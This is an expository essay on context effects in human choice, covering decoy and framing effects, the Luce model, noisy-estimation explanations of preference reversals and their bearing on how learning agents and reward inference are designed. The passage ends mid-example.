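# Context-Dependent Human Choice in the Design of Learning Agents

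## Context effects in human choice and the parts of a learning problem

A context effect occurs when a person's choice between the same options changes because of the wording of the problem, the procedure for answering it or the other options available. Chen, Chang and Howes (2021), in *Apparently Irrational Choice as Optimal Sequential Decision Making*, give the example of someone who chooses an apple over a cake for health reasons, but switches to the original cake when a second, similar cake with more sugar is added. Howes, Warren and colleagues (2016), in *Why Contextual Preference Reversals Maximize Expected Value*, put the sugar at 30 grams in the original cake and 40 in the sweeter one. The sweeter cake is the least healthy of the three options, and adding it does not change the amount of sugar in the original cake.

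Psychologists call such a switch a preference reversal, and many have treated it as evidence of irrationality. Amos Tversky and Itamar Simonson wrote in 1993 that people in these experiments "often perform unnecessary computations and attend to irrelevant aspects of the situation". Chen and colleagues disagree. They built a machine-learning program that chooses among gambles, and it earned more when it could compare the gambles with one another, as people do, than when it could only value each one separately.

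A designer has to decide whether the definition of a machine's learning problem should reflect context effects in human choice and, if so, in which part. The parts to settle before training are what the machine can observe and compute, how it models the people whose choices it sees, and what the training maximises. Context effects could be included in any of these, with very different results.

### Three effects of the menu

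The set of options a person chooses from is the menu (some papers call it the "choice set"). Most experiments on menus use options with two relevant attributes, such as price and quality, so each option is a point on a graph. One option is better on price and another on quality, and the experimenter tries to make them about equally attractive. The experimenter also adds a third option, the decoy. The option that the decoy should help is the target, and the other is the competitor.

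In the attraction effect, the decoy lies near the target and is plainly worse than it: no better on either attribute and worse on at least one. Against the competitor the decoy still wins on one attribute, so only the target clearly beats it. The target's share of choices rises. (The apple and the cakes fit this pattern only if the ordinary cake has something besides health in its favour, such as taste. On sugar alone the apple beats both cakes.)

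In the compromise effect, the decoy is about as good as the other two options but more extreme. If the target is the expensive, high-quality option, the decoy is even more expensive and higher in quality. This puts the target in the middle of the range, and people choose it more often than when it is at one end. In the similarity effect, the decoy is nearly a copy of one option and about equally good. People who like that kind of option split their choices between the two, so the dissimilar option becomes more popular relative to the one the decoy resembles. Papers differ on which option they call the target in a similarity test, so "similar" and "dissimilar" are clearer labels.

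Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto discovered the attraction effect. Their technical report *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives* (1981), on which their 1982 journal article was based, describes an experiment with 153 business students and six kinds of product. One choice was between a six-pack of beer at $1.80, rated 50 out of 100 for quality, and a six-pack at $2.60, rated 70. A decoy for the cheaper beer also cost $1.80 but was rated only 40. Two weeks later, 102 of the students chose again without decoys.

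When the menu had only two beers, 43% of people chose the cheaper one and 57% the better one. Adding a decoy inferior to the cheaper beer raised that beer's share to 49%, and adding one inferior to the better beer raised that beer's share to 69%. Each of the six products gave two such comparisons. The target, meaning the option the decoy was designed to favor, gained share in ten of the twelve, and the average gain across all twelve was 7 percentage points. Only 2% of choices went to the decoy. Decoys that extended the range of the target's weaker attribute added about 13 points to its share, while decoys that fell between the two original options on its stronger attribute added 4. The 7-point average combines comparisons between different people with comparisons of the same people's choices at two times. Among students who answered both times, the target's share rose by only 3 points, and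 63% of the 109 choices that switched between target and competitor went to the target.

Douglas Wedell's 1991 experiments used gambles, whose expected value is easy to calculate (the probability of winning times the prize). As Howes and colleagues describe them, a participant might choose among an 83% chance of $12, a 67% chance of $15 and a decoy with a 78% chance of $10. The decoy has a lower probability and a smaller prize than the $12 gamble, but a higher probability than the $15 gamble. A matching problem kept the first two gambles but changed the decoy to a 62% chance of $13. This decoy has a lower probability and a smaller prize than the $15 gamble, but a larger prize than the $12 gamble. The expected values of the two main gambles are nearly identical, at $9.96 and $10.05.

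Each participant answered both versions, so Wedell could count how often a person switched between the $12 and $15 gambles in the direction the decoy favoured. This happened in about 20% of cases. Because people also switch for no particular reason, he counted switches in the opposite direction too. Switches in the decoy's favoured direction were more common for three of the four decoy positions he tried. In the fourth, both main gambles offered a larger prize than the decoy, so it favoured neither, and the effect disappeared. Adding a third option is therefore not enough to produce the effect, because the option also has to be clearly worse than only one of the main gambles.

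When people choose between beers or gambles, a change of choice might reflect a change in how much they want the options. Jennifer Trueblood removed that possibility in 2012 with a task about criminal suspects. Students saw three suspects, each with two eyewitness testimonies rated from 0 to 100 for strength, and picked the one most likely to have committed the crime. The instructions gave the two witnesses equal weight. Trueblood tested each of the three effects in a separate experiment and found all of them.

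| Test | Students | Share for the option the decoy should favour | Share for its rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attraction, decoy worse on the target's weak attribute | 47 | 56% | 39% |
| Attraction, decoy worse on the target's strong attribute | 47 | 52% | 39% |
| Attraction, decoy worse on both attributes | 47 | 52% | 41% |
| Compromise | 52 | 48% | 38% |
| Similarity | 51 | 51% | 30% |

Chen and colleagues use Trueblood's data as their human benchmark and report an average attraction effect of 0.17, compared with 0.14 for Wedell's gambles. The 0.17 matches the effect of the strongest of Trueblood's three decoys. The average over all three is about 0.14, so the two experiments agree more closely than it appears from the quoted figures.

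Other organisms show these effects too. Howes and colleagues list reports of birds, bees and amoeba-like organisms reversing their preferences when the set of options changes. Shopping habits, or a wish to justify a purchase to an experimenter, cannot explain all of these cases.

### Framing

People's choices can change when the same options are worded differently. A frame is one of several descriptions of the same options or outcomes, and a framing effect is a difference in choice between frames. The best-known example is a problem that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1981. *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes* (McKenzie, Sher and colleagues, 2025) reprints it in full. In the problem, the United States is preparing for a disease that will probably kill 600 people, and there are two programmes to choose from. In the gain frame, Program A will save 200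 people, and Program B has a one-third probability of saving all 600 and a two-thirds probability of saving no one. In the loss frame, 400 people will die under Program C, and Program D has a one-third probability that nobody will die and a two-thirds probability that all 600 will.

Saving 200 out of 600 means losing 400, so A and C have the same outcome, and so do B and D. Yet 72% of Tversky and Kahneman's respondents chose the certain option, Program A, in the gain frame, and 78% of a second group chose the risky option, Program D, in the loss frame. Framing effects also occur without a gamble. In an example from McKenzie and colleagues, people rate a medical treatment more highly when they read that 85% of patients survive at least five years than when they read that 15% die within five years.

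Description invariance is the principle that equivalent descriptions should lead to the same choice. Whether people who violate it are making a mistake depends partly on what they can infer from the wording. For a machine, a more basic question is whether the wording is part of the option. If a program takes the text of the problem as its input, Programs A and C are two different inputs, and nothing guarantees that it will treat them alike. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) tested Jev, an AI decision model, on a framing task. In an edited version of the task, Jev chose the certain option in all 1,000 responses, regardless of the frame or the order of the answers. However, the probabilities it returned with those answers shifted strongly with the frame, which a test that recorded only the choices would have missed.

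### The Luce model and independence of irrelevant alternatives

To say exactly what a decoy disturbs, one needs a model of choice without context effects. The usual one goes back to the psychologist R. Duncan Luce's 1959 book on individual choice. Each option $X$ has a value $v(X)$, and the probability of choosing option $A$ from menu $M$ is proportional to the exponential of its value:

$$P(A \mid M) = \frac{e^{v(A)}}{\sum_{X \in M} e^{v(X)}}$$

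People who follow this rule choose better options more often, but they do not always choose the best one. Researchers who infer goals from behaviour call such people Boltzmann-rational. When there are only two options, the rule is the Bradley–Terry model.

Divide the probability of $A$ by the probability of $B$ on the same menu. The sum in the denominator is the same for both and cancels:

$$\frac{P(A \mid M)}{P(B \mid M)} = e^{v(A) - v(B)}$$

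The right-hand side does not include any other option on the menu, so the odds of choosing $A$ over $B$ do not depend on what else is available. This property is called the independence of irrelevant alternatives, or IIA. Suppose the apple has value 1 and the ordinary cake value 0. The odds of choosing the apple over the cake are then about 2.7 to 1, so the person takes the apple 73% of the time. Adding the sweeter cake, with a value of −2, changes the shares to roughly 70% for the apple, 26% for the ordinary cake and 4% for the sweeter one, but the odds between the first two are still 2.7 to 1. Under the Luce model, a new option always takes share from the others in proportion to what they had.

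A textbook example shows how this fails. A commuter is indifferent between driving and taking a red bus, so each has a probability of one half. The bus company then adds a blue bus that is identical except for its colour. All three options have the same value, so the Luce model gives each a probability of one third, and the probability of driving falls from one half to one third. But a commuter who does not care about colour would still drive half the time and take each bus a quarter of the time. The odds of car to red bus would then rise from 1:1 to 2:1, which violates IIA.

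The buses are an extreme case of the similarity effect, which choice theorists could account for well before anyone reported the attraction effect. Huber and colleagues recount that in Tversky's elimination by aspects (1972) and several later models, similar options take share mainly from each other. All of these models kept a weaker condition called regularity, under which adding an option to a menu can never increase the probability of choosing one that was already there. The bus example satisfies regularity, since the red bus's share falls from a half to a quarter.

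The attraction effect breaks regularity too. Without a decoy, 57% of the students chose the $2.60 beer. If 2% of people choose the decoy when it is added, as happened across the whole experiment, the Luce model predicts that the beer's share will fall to about 56%, but it rose to 69%. Fixed values for the three beers cannot produce such a rise, and allowing for similarity makes the fit worse, because the decoy most resembles the option it helps.

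One solution is to let the value of an option depend on the other options available. Pfannschmidt, Gupta and Hüllermeier (2019) do this for machine learning in *Learning Choice Functions*. They call a choice rule context-dependent if, for some two menus that both contain $x$ and $y$, it chooses $x$ but not $y$ from one and $y$ but not $x$ from the other. An ordinary utility function cannot produce this reversal because it scores each option alone, so they replace it with a function $U(x, C)$ of the option $x$ and the set $C$ of other options. In one small example, each option's score is its own value plus an amount for every other option present. Option $a$ scores 1.1 and $b$ scores 0.8 when the third option is $c$, but $a$ scores 0.7 and $b$ scores 0.9 when the third option is $d$.

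If the function that scores options could change arbitrarily with the menu, it would fit any choices, and choices from one menu would not help predict choices from another. Pfannschmidt and colleagues therefore restrict how the function can depend on the menu. One of their neural networks adds up the influences of the other options one pair at a time, and another reduces the rest of the menu to a single average before it scores an option.

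### Failures to replicate the attraction effect

How serious a problem the attraction effect is for models like Luce's depends on how common it is, and in 2014 two groups of marketing researchers reported that it is rather rare. In *The Limits of Attraction*, Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014) pointed out that nearly all the evidence came from options that researchers had reduced to two numbers each. They ran 19 studies with options that people could taste, look at or recognise, including soft drinks, fruit, films and photographs of hotel rooms, and none produced an attraction effect. In one study, people tasted cherry Kool-Aid, grape Kool-Aid and a watered-down grape decoy. The decoy appeared to reduce the full-strength grape drink's share, from 53% to 39% (p = .06).

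Studies that kept the options the same and changed only how people saw them are more informative. One set of gambles offered a 73% chance of $12 or a 28% chance of $33, with a 28% chance of $30 as the decoy. When participants read the probabilities as numbers, the decoy raised the $33 gamble's share of choices from 21% to 37%. When they saw the probabilities as shaded areas of a wheel, its share went from 34% to 35%. The wheel evidently affected choices even without the decoy, since the $33 gamble's share was then 13 points higher than with numbers. Results for televisions were similar. With numerical quality ratings, the decoy raised the target's share from 33% to 57%. With sample images, the share fell from 53% to 35%, although that fall did not replicate in a repeat with about 4,000 respondents.

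Across the whole project, Frederick and colleagues found the attraction effect in four of five tests with purely numerical options and in two of five where a picture or verbal description accompanied the numbers. They found it in none of the 27 tests where people could perceive at least one attribute directly. Yang and Lynn (2014), in *More Evidence Challenging the Robustness and Usefulness of the Attraction Effect*, made 91 attempts across 23 product classes and got 11 reliable effects, fewer than expected given the statistical power of their studies. When the options included pictures or meaningful verbal descriptions, the effect appeared no more often than chance would predict.

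Huber, Payne and Puto replied the same year. They argued that the effect needs four conditions: people must not already have a strong preference between target and competitor, they must notice that the target beats the decoy, they must weigh the attributes in broadly similar ways, and they must not strongly like or dislike the decoy. On this view, many of the failures were predictable. The argument is convincing for the drinks, because someone who dislikes grape will not choose it just because a weaker grape drink is also available. It is less convincing for the gambles, because the better gamble is easy to spot when two identical wheels offer prizes of $33 and $30, and the same gambles did show the effect when the probabilities were given in digits.

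Later work found conditions under which the effect reliably reverses, and the decoy drives people away from the target. Spektor, Kellen and Hotaling (2018), in *When the Good Looks Bad*, studied this repulsion effect in four preregistered experiments on perceptual judgement. One possible explanation is tainting. *Factors that promote the repulsion effect in preferential choice* gives the example of a choice between an apple, a good orange and a mouldy orange. The good orange is obviously better than the mouldy one, but the sight of mould reminds people that oranges go off. If tainting is the cause, repulsion should be strongest when the decoy is very close to the target. In perceptual tasks, repulsion does weaken as the distance between them grows, and eventually turns into attraction.

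Researchers now debate where the attraction effect occurs rather than whether it exists. In *Preferential attraction effects with visual stimuli*, Brendl, Atasoy and Samson (2023) examine whether the effect depends on a visual attribute varying in amount or in kind. The effect also differs widely between individuals, and most of the evidence comes from hypothetical choices. It seems reliable when people read two numbers per option, inconsistent elsewhere, and reversed in some settings. A machine programmed simply to favour whatever option beats a decoy would therefore copy how people choose between rows of figures, but would get their choices among drinks or photographs wrong.

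### The parts of a learning problem

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by letting it act, giving it a numerical reward after each action, and adjusting it to collect more reward over time. Nobody shows the agent the correct action, so it has to learn by trial and error which ways of acting bring more reward over a whole sequence of steps.

When the agent cannot see everything that matters, the usual formal description is a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. At each step $t$ the world is in some state that the agent cannot see directly. The agent takes an action $a_t$, receives a reward $r_t$, and gets an observation, a partial and often noisy sign of the state. Its policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in light of everything it has observed and done so far. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward,

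$$E\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^{\,t-1} r_t\right],$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

An agent that has to pick the healthiest item from a canteen counter might observe a noisy reading of each item's sugar content. It might also observe comparisons, such as a signal that one cake has less sugar than another. With only the separate readings, the agent can compare an ordinary cake with a sweeter one only through its noisy estimates of each. If the designer also supplies comparisons, the sweeter cake can affect the agent's estimate of the ordinary one.

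The agent's actions can include steps of thought as well as picking up food. Chen and colleagues treat working out the value of one option, or comparing two options on one attribute, as actions, each with a small penalty. The agent then has to learn how much to think about a choice and which kind of thinking to do. Observations and actions of this sort together determine what the agent can know and compute.

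The objective is the quantity that training maximises or minimises. In reinforcement learning it comes from the reward. In systems that learn from examples it is usually a loss, a measure of error that training reduces. The canteen agent's reward could be the healthiness of the item it picks, so that the ordinary cake earns the same reward whether or not a sweeter one is beside it. A designer could instead add a bonus for picking an item that is healthier than a neighbouring one. The difference is clearest when the sugar readings are perfect. With the plain reward the agent takes the apple every time, whereas with a large enough bonus it takes the ordinary cake, even though its reading of the cake's sugar content is exact.

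Some systems also need a model of the human. A reward that captures what people want is often hard to write down, so researchers estimate one from people's choices, demonstrations or ratings, a process called reward inference. *Human irrationality* (2021) reports that earlier work had found better results with more accurate models of human behaviour, and examines how much is lost when a robot assumes an irrational person is rational. It also raises the possibility that some kinds of irrationality make behaviour too ambiguous for any robot to recover the person's goals.

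Suppose a system observes the person at the canteen and assumes that they follow the Luce model. The person mostly takes the apple when the menu has one cake, but mostly takes the ordinary cake when the menu also has a sweeter one. Under that assumption, the first menu implies that the apple has a higher value than the ordinary cake, and the second implies the reverse. No single pair of values fits both sets of choices, so the system will settle on a compromise that depends on how often it saw each menu. A system whose model allows the sweeter cake to raise the ordinary cake's share of choices can use the same values for all three items on both menus.

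## How comparing options improves noisy estimates of their value

Howes and colleagues argue that comparing options helps people because they seldom know each option's exact value. If they did, comparison would add nothing. Most people can only roughly calculate what a 67% chance of $15 is worth, but they can easily see that 67% is less than 83%. If the errors in the calculation and the comparison are at least partly independent, someone who uses both will earn more on average than someone who only calculates. They will also sometimes change their preference between two options when a third is added, as Wedell's participants did.

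This kind of explanation, called computational rationality, treats behaviour as the best available given limits on computation and perception. Researchers state the limits, work out which choices would earn the most within them, and check whether people make those choices.

### What a single comparison reveals

Suppose the values of a target, a competitor and a decoy are independent draws from a normal distribution with a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 5. The chooser knows the distribution but nothing else about the options, so the best estimate of each value is 20. The chooser then learns only that the target is worth more than the decoy.

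The target is now the larger of two draws and the decoy the smaller. On average, the larger of two draws from a normal distribution exceeds the mean by 0.564 standard deviations:

$$E[\text{target}] = \mu + \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{\pi}} \approx 20 + 0.564 \times 5 \approx 22.8$$

By symmetry, the decoy's expected value falls to about 17.2. The competitor's stays at 20 because the comparison did not involve it. The target is therefore the better choice by 2.8 on average. If the chooser had learned instead that the competitor beats the decoy, the competitor would have had the same advantage over the target.

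Howes and colleagues give a version of the argument that does not assume a normal distribution. Three different values can be ranked in six orders, all equally likely if the values come from the same distribution. The target's value is higher than the decoy's in three of these orders, and in two of those three it is also higher than the competitor's. Learning that the target is better than the decoy therefore raises the probability that it is better than the competitor from one half to two thirds.

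Now give the chooser a direct but noisy reading of each option's value, with a normally distributed error of standard deviation $s$. The reading reduces the uncertainty about an option from 5 to

$$\tau = \frac{5s}{\sqrt{25+s^2}}$$

If all three readings are 20, learning that the target beats the decoy raises the target's estimate by $0.564\,\tau$ and lowers the decoy's by the same amount. The last column of the table shows how far the competitor's reading would have to exceed the target's for the chooser to prefer the competitor.

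| Error in each reading | Target | Competitor | Decoy | Lead the competitor needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No readings | 22.8 | 20 | 17.2 | – |
| 10 | 22.5 | 20 | 17.5 | 12.6 |
| 5 | 22.0 | 20 | 18.0 | 4.0 |
| 2 | 21.0 | 20 | 19.0 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 20.6 | 20 | 19.4 | 0.6 |

The target's advantage approaches zero as the error does. With exact readings, the chooser already knows that the target beats the decoy and by how much, so the comparison adds nothing. In practice, the decoy's reading will usually be lower than the target's, so the comparison is less surprising and the shift is smaller than in the table.

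### Gambles with two attributes

The full model of Howes and colleagues applies the same reasoning to gambles. A simulated chooser gets a noisy calculation of each gamble's expected value. For every pair of gambles it also observes which has the higher probability and which the larger prize, or that the two are about equal, and these observations can be wrong too. It then picks the gamble with the highest expected value given everything it has observed. To find those expected values, Howes and colleagues generated up to fifty billion random menus and averaged the true values across menus that had produced the same observations. (In *Implications of Human Irrationality for Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Chen, Chang and Howes replaced this exhaustive sampling with a learning agent.)

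In one test, every probability from 0 to 1 was equally likely and the prizes averaged 100. Random picks would have earned about 50 per choice, and perfect picks would have earned 75.69. When the simulated chooser calculated values exactly, it earned the maximum whether or not it could also compare the options. Its earnings fell as its calculations became noisier, but more slowly when it could also compare the options.

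Preference reversals followed the same pattern. The simulated chooser made none when its calculations were exact, more as they became noisier, and fewer as its comparisons became less reliable. Howes and colleagues adjusted the two kinds of noise and the weight given to probabilities, and matched Wedell's results with an average error of 1.2 percentage points. The simulation also reproduced the lack of effect at the one decoy position that had not influenced people's choices.

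The model has three adjustable parameters, so its good fit is not very surprising. In a second, more demanding test, Howes and colleagues fitted the model only to switches against the direction the decoy favoured, then used it to predict switches in the favoured direction. The model correctly predicted which three decoy positions would have an effect, but overestimated the size of the effect. If the model is right, Wedell's participants made less use of the decoy than they should have.

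### Options that are easy to compare

The economist Paulo Natenzon reached a similar conclusion without treating comparison as a separate observation. In his model, the Bayesian probit, the chooser gets one noisy signal of each option's value, and the errors can be correlated. Similar options tend to have similar errors, which cancel when the chooser looks at the difference between them. As Natenzon (2016) sets out in *Preference reversal or limited sampling?*, the probability of choosing $i$ over $j$ from a menu of two is

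$$P(i \mid \{i,j\}) = \Phi\left(\sqrt{\frac{p}{2}}\;\frac{\mu_i-\mu_j}{\sqrt{1-\sigma_{ij}}}\right)$$

Here $\mu_i$ and $\mu_j$ are the true values, $p$ is the precision of the signals, $\sigma_{ij}$ is the correlation between their errors, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the correlation is close to 1, the choice is nearly certain even when the values differ only slightly. With three options, the chooser combines the signals with the prior belief that all the options come from the same population, and picks the option with the highest expected value.

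Natenzon tested the model on mating choices that Amanda Lea and Michael Ryan had recorded in female túngara frogs. Each frog heard simulated male calls from different loudspeakers and approached one.

| Calls | Chose A | Chose B | Chose C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 37% | 63% | – |
| B and C | – | 69% | 31% |
| A and C | 84% | – | 16% |
| A, B and C | 55% | 28% | 17% |
| A and B, with C audible but out of reach | 61% | 39% | – |

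In pairs, the frogs ranked B above A and A above C. When they heard all three, most chose A. Lea and Ryan concluded that the frogs were irrational. In his 2015 reply, *Comment on “Irrationality in mate choice revealed by túngara frogs”*, Natenzon points to the error rates. B and C differ most in value, so they should be the easiest pair to compare, but the frogs chose the worse call 31% of the time between B and C and only 16% of the time between A and C. Something other than the difference in value must make A and C easier to compare, and their calls were in fact more alike. By the same two-thirds argument, a frog that is sure only that A beats C should choose A.

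The model's fitted shares for the three calls were 57%, 26% and 17%, close to the observed ones. The best model with fixed values and random errors gave 48%, 35% and 17%. The closer fit is weak evidence by itself, since Natenzon lists seven estimated parameters for a table with only six independent proportions. He also left out the last row of the table and predicted it from the others. His model predicted a 61% share for A, the same as the observed share, while the fixed-value model predicted 42%.

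Natenzon accepts that if B really is the best call, the decoy made the frogs choose worse. He claims that the frogs' way of choosing does well on average over random sets of males, but that it failed on this set. In the published version, *Random Choice and Learning* (2019), Natenzon extends the model to people, and it accommodates the compromise effect as well as the attraction effect.

### Noise that enters while adding up

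Comparison can also help someone who sees every value clearly but makes errors when adding them up. In *Economic irrationality is optimal during noisy decision making*, Tsetsos, Moran and colleagues (2016) showed 28 people two streams of bars side by side, nine pairs in a row at 400 milliseconds a pair. Participants had to say which stream was taller on average and were paid for accurate answers. Tsetsos and colleagues propose that people use "selective integration", shrinking the shorter bar in each pair before adding it to that stream's running total. The choice then depends on how often a stream has the taller bar as well as on its total height.

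The rule can lead to circular preferences. Suppose three job candidates take the same three tests. The first scores 1, 2 and 3, the second scores 3, 1 and 2, and the third scores 2, 3 and 1, so each has a total of 6. But the first candidate beats the second on two tests, the second beats the third on two, and the third beats the first on two. If an employer compares two candidates at a time and halves the lower score on each test, each of these winners is ahead by 5.5 to 4.5, and there is no best candidate. Under standard economic theory, such a cycle is irrational.

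The bars worked the same way. When two streams had the same average height, participants chose the one whose bar was taller more often 61%, 63% and 62% of the time in the three pairings. In another experiment, 21 people judged the same three streams many times, and 11 showed statistically significant cycles in their choices. Only three did under a stricter test, which Tsetsos and colleagues consider too conservative for their task.

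If the employer adds perfectly, halving the lower scores can only do harm, because it discards information. It becomes useful when the employer makes errors in the addition. Suppose one candidate scores 5, 5, 2 and another 4, 4, 3. The totals are 12 and 11, and a small mistake could reverse them. After halving, they are 11 and 7, so it would take a much larger mistake to reverse them. The rule sometimes picks the wrong person. For example, scores of 5, 3, 3 beat 2, 4, 4 by 11 to 10, but lose by 9 to 8 after halving.

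Tsetsos and colleagues simulated this trade-off with twelve pairs of samples. Without "late" noise, which is added as the samples are being summed, it was best not to shrink the losing samples at all. Shrinking them helped more as late noise increased, and less as noise in the samples themselves increased. People seemed to fit this pattern. In four experiments, those whose choices implied more late noise also shrank the losing bars more, with correlations between 0.52 and 0.81. *Clarifying the role of an unavailable distractor in human multiattribute choice* reports a weaker correlation of the same kind, of at least 0.43, for options with several attributes.

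"Optimal" here means optimal for a brain that cannot make all its signals stronger. Tsetsos and colleagues say that amplifying both streams equally might work better by reducing the effect of the late noise, but they think metabolic and computational limits prevent it. A machine that can scale its signals freely would not need to copy this bias.

### What a decoy costs

In Wedell's experiment, choosing the gamble that the decoy favoured cost almost nothing, because the two main gambles were within nine cents of each other in expected value. Farmer, Warren and colleagues (2016), in *The Effect of Expected Value on Attraction Effect Preference Reversals*, note that most studies of the attraction effect make the target and competitor equally good. Researchers do this so that the decoy can sway the choice. Anyone who avoids the decoy therefore maximises value, whichever of the two they pick.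 Such studies show that people violate independence of irrelevant alternatives, but not that the violation makes them worse off.

Farmer and colleagues therefore made the options unequal. In their first experiment, people saw gambles drawn as grids of coloured squares, and the expected values of the target and competitor differed by 0, 3, 6 or 9 points. The attraction effect was significant at differences of 0 and 3 but not at 6 or 9. In another experiment, the gambles were described in words, and one was worth 0%, 20%, 100% or 300% more than the other. The effect shrank steadily as the difference grew and was gone at 300%. It was significant at 20%, but at 100% it was significant only after Farmer and colleagues excluded people who often chose the decoy.

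A decoy can therefore make people choose a worse option. This is compatible with the noisy-calculation account, because the strategy that earns the most over many menus will still lose on some of them. In the worked example with a reading error of 5, the competitor's reading must lead by 4, so the chooser will sometimes pass over a competitor that is worth more. The account also fits the shrinking effect, since a large difference in value shows up even in a rough calculation.

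Farmer and colleagues used each gamble as the target equally often, which fits the account less well. The decoy's position gave no information about which gamble was better, and a participant who had realised this would have earned more by ignoring the decoy.

### How options reach the menu

The two-thirds argument depends on the decoy being drawn independently from the same source as the other options. If the decoy is instead made as a slightly worse copy of the target, the target is certain to beat it, however good or bad the target is. Learning that the target beats the decoy then gives no information about the target's value, so in the worked example the target and the competitor would both stay at 20.

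Experimenters place decoys deliberately, and so do sellers who want to steer their customers. Howes and colleagues matched the spread of their simulated prizes to Wedell's, but their simulated chooser learned from menus of three independent gambles, whereas Wedell placed his decoys on purpose. To explain his data, they have to assume that people in the laboratory use a habit suited to other menus. That is plausible, but reversals in the laboratory are not evidence for it, because they would look the same if the habit had never been useful anywhere.

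The account depends less on how the two attributes are related. Outside the laboratory, a gamble with a big prize usually has a small chance of winning. Howes and colleagues built in this negative correlation and found that the reversal rate hardly changed until the correlation was stronger than about −0.9. At −1 all the gambles are equally good, and the effect turned slightly negative because choices of the decoy replaced choices of the target.

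Another objection is that if a decoy teaches people something about the target's lasting value, they should still know it after the decoy is gone. *Learning What to Want* argues that they don't, because researchers can produce the same context effect in the same people repeatedly. It holds instead that value itself depends on the context. But the effect would also recur if people forgot what they had learned and made a new rough calculation each time. Such forgetting is plausible for Farmer's participants, who made 256 similar choices between gambles without feedback, but less plausible for shoppers choosing between two beers they know well.

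### One explanation for three effects

Howes and colleagues also ran their simulated chooser on compromise and similarity menus, and it reproduced both effects, for different reasons. In the similarity effect, near-copies split choices between them, as with the red and blue buses. This predicts that people will often choose the decoy, and about 20% of Trueblood's students chose it.

The compromise effect depends on a gamble's value being the product of its probability and its prize. Suppose the probability and the prize (as a fraction of the largest possible prize) are independent and equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. Of three draws of either quantity, the highest is 3/4 on average, the middle one 1/2 and the lowest 1/4. The table shows the expected values this implies when the chooser knows only how the gambles rank on probability and prize.

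| Option | Ranks on the two attributes | If value is a product | If value is a sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attraction: target | highest, middle | 0.38 | 1.25 |
| Attraction: competitor | lowest, highest | 0.19 | 1.00 |
| Attraction: decoy | middle, lowest | 0.13 | 0.75 |
| Compromise: middle option | middle, middle | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| Compromise: either extreme | highest, lowest | 0.19 | 1.00 |

The attraction target is ahead in both columns, whether value is a product or a sum, but the compromise option is ahead only if value is a product. In Trueblood's task, value is a sum because the testimonies are equally weighted, yet the students still preferred the suspect in the middle. Ranks alone do not explain that preference, and Howes and colleagues simulated only gambles.

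*Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes* (2026) finds the same gap in a rule that is not claimed to be optimal. Under that rule, people add up an option's ranks on each attribute, weighted by how much attention they give that attribute. A decoy raises the target's rank on one attribute without raising the competitor's, which is enough to produce the attraction effect. But no weighting makes the middle option the most popular choice on a compromise menu.

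### Explanations that do not need optimality

Psychologists already had several models of human choice that produce context effects, without claiming that the process maximizes reward. In multialternative decision field theory, attention moves between attributes while preferences build up, and options inhibit one another more strongly the closer they are. The decoy takes on a negative value, which boosts the nearby target more than the distant competitor. In the leaky competing accumulator model, disadvantages count for more than advantages. The competitor has a large disadvantage against both the target and the decoy, whereas the target has one only against the competitor.

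Howes and colleagues reply that such mechanisms may be how the brain carries out, or approximates, the best policy. They also concede that a process can produce reversals without maximising anything, which makes it hard to accept their conclusion that reversals are "evidence that people are value maximizing". A person who compares options out of habit, or to have a reason to give the experimenter, would also show reversals. The noise argument does establish that comparing options can improve choices, and it predicts when the effect should grow or shrink.

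Some of the model's predictions fail, or hold only for some people. A phantom decoy is an option that people can see but not choose, and that is better than the target. The model predicts that people will choose the target less often when there is a phantom, because the phantom shows that the target is not the best of the three options. A study of lotteries found this, but Jonathan Pettibone and Douglas Wedell found mostly the opposite with consumer products. Of their 262 participants, 79 chose the target more often when there was a phantom, 27 chose it less often, and the rest showed little or no consistent effect. In later work by other researchers, the direction of the effect depended on whether people knew beforehand that the phantom was unavailable, a difference the model has no straightforward way to represent.

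Varying viewing time is a better test of the account. Pettibone found that the attraction effect grew as viewing time rose from two to eight seconds, which Howes and colleagues explain by assuming that time pressure makes comparisons less reliable. But more time should also make calculations more exact, so the account predicts that the effect should eventually shrink.

In *Fast, Then Slow*, Gaudeul and Crosetto (2023) tested for this using a task with a right answer. Participants bought a fixed amount of petrol from several offers and kept any money left over. Each offer showed a quantity and a price, but not the price per litre. Participants had an incentive to choose quickly and could then change their minds. They favoured the target in the first few seconds and moved away from it over the next twenty or so. The effect fell to zero in one experiment and to about a third of its peak in the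 other. It stayed large only when the target and the competitor had the same price per litre.

One would expect this pattern if comparisons come quickly and calculations improve slowly. The pattern isn't conclusive evidence for that explanation, because Gaudeul and Crosetto reproduce it with a process model in which options race towards a threshold and people can revise their choices. They attribute the attraction effect to a quick rule of thumb that people can override by thinking for longer. They also found hardly any similarity effect, and a reversed compromise effect in which participants initially preferred the extreme offers to the middle one. Howes and colleagues predict the opposite preference for gambles.

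## What the menu and the wording tell a person who has to choose

An extra option can be useful even to someone who would never pick it, because they can learn something from the fact that it was offered. The standard example comes from *Games and Decisions*, a 1957 book by R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa. A man in a strange city walks into a modest restaurant, where the waiter offers him salmon or a more expensive steak. He would order steak in a good restaurant, but he doesn't trust this one, so he orders the salmon. The waiter then returns and says the kitchen also has snails and frog legs. The man detests both, but the offer suggests to him that the restaurant is a good one, so he changes his order to steak.

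His choices violate independence of irrelevant alternatives, but they make sense. A kitchen that serves frog legs probably has a skilled cook, who is less likely to ruin a steak.

Some invented numbers make the reasoning explicit. Suppose 30% of such restaurants have a good cook, half of these serve frog legs, and only 5% of the others do. The salmon is worth 5 to the man whoever cooks it, while the steak is worth 10 from a good cook and 0 from a bad one. The waiter's first list has no frog legs, so the probability of a good cook is

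$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.5}{0.3 \times 0.5 + 0.7 \times 0.95} \approx 0.18$$

and the steak is worth only 1.8 on average. Once the waiter mentions frog legs, the probability becomes

$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.5}{0.3 \times 0.5 + 0.7 \times 0.05} \approx 0.81$$

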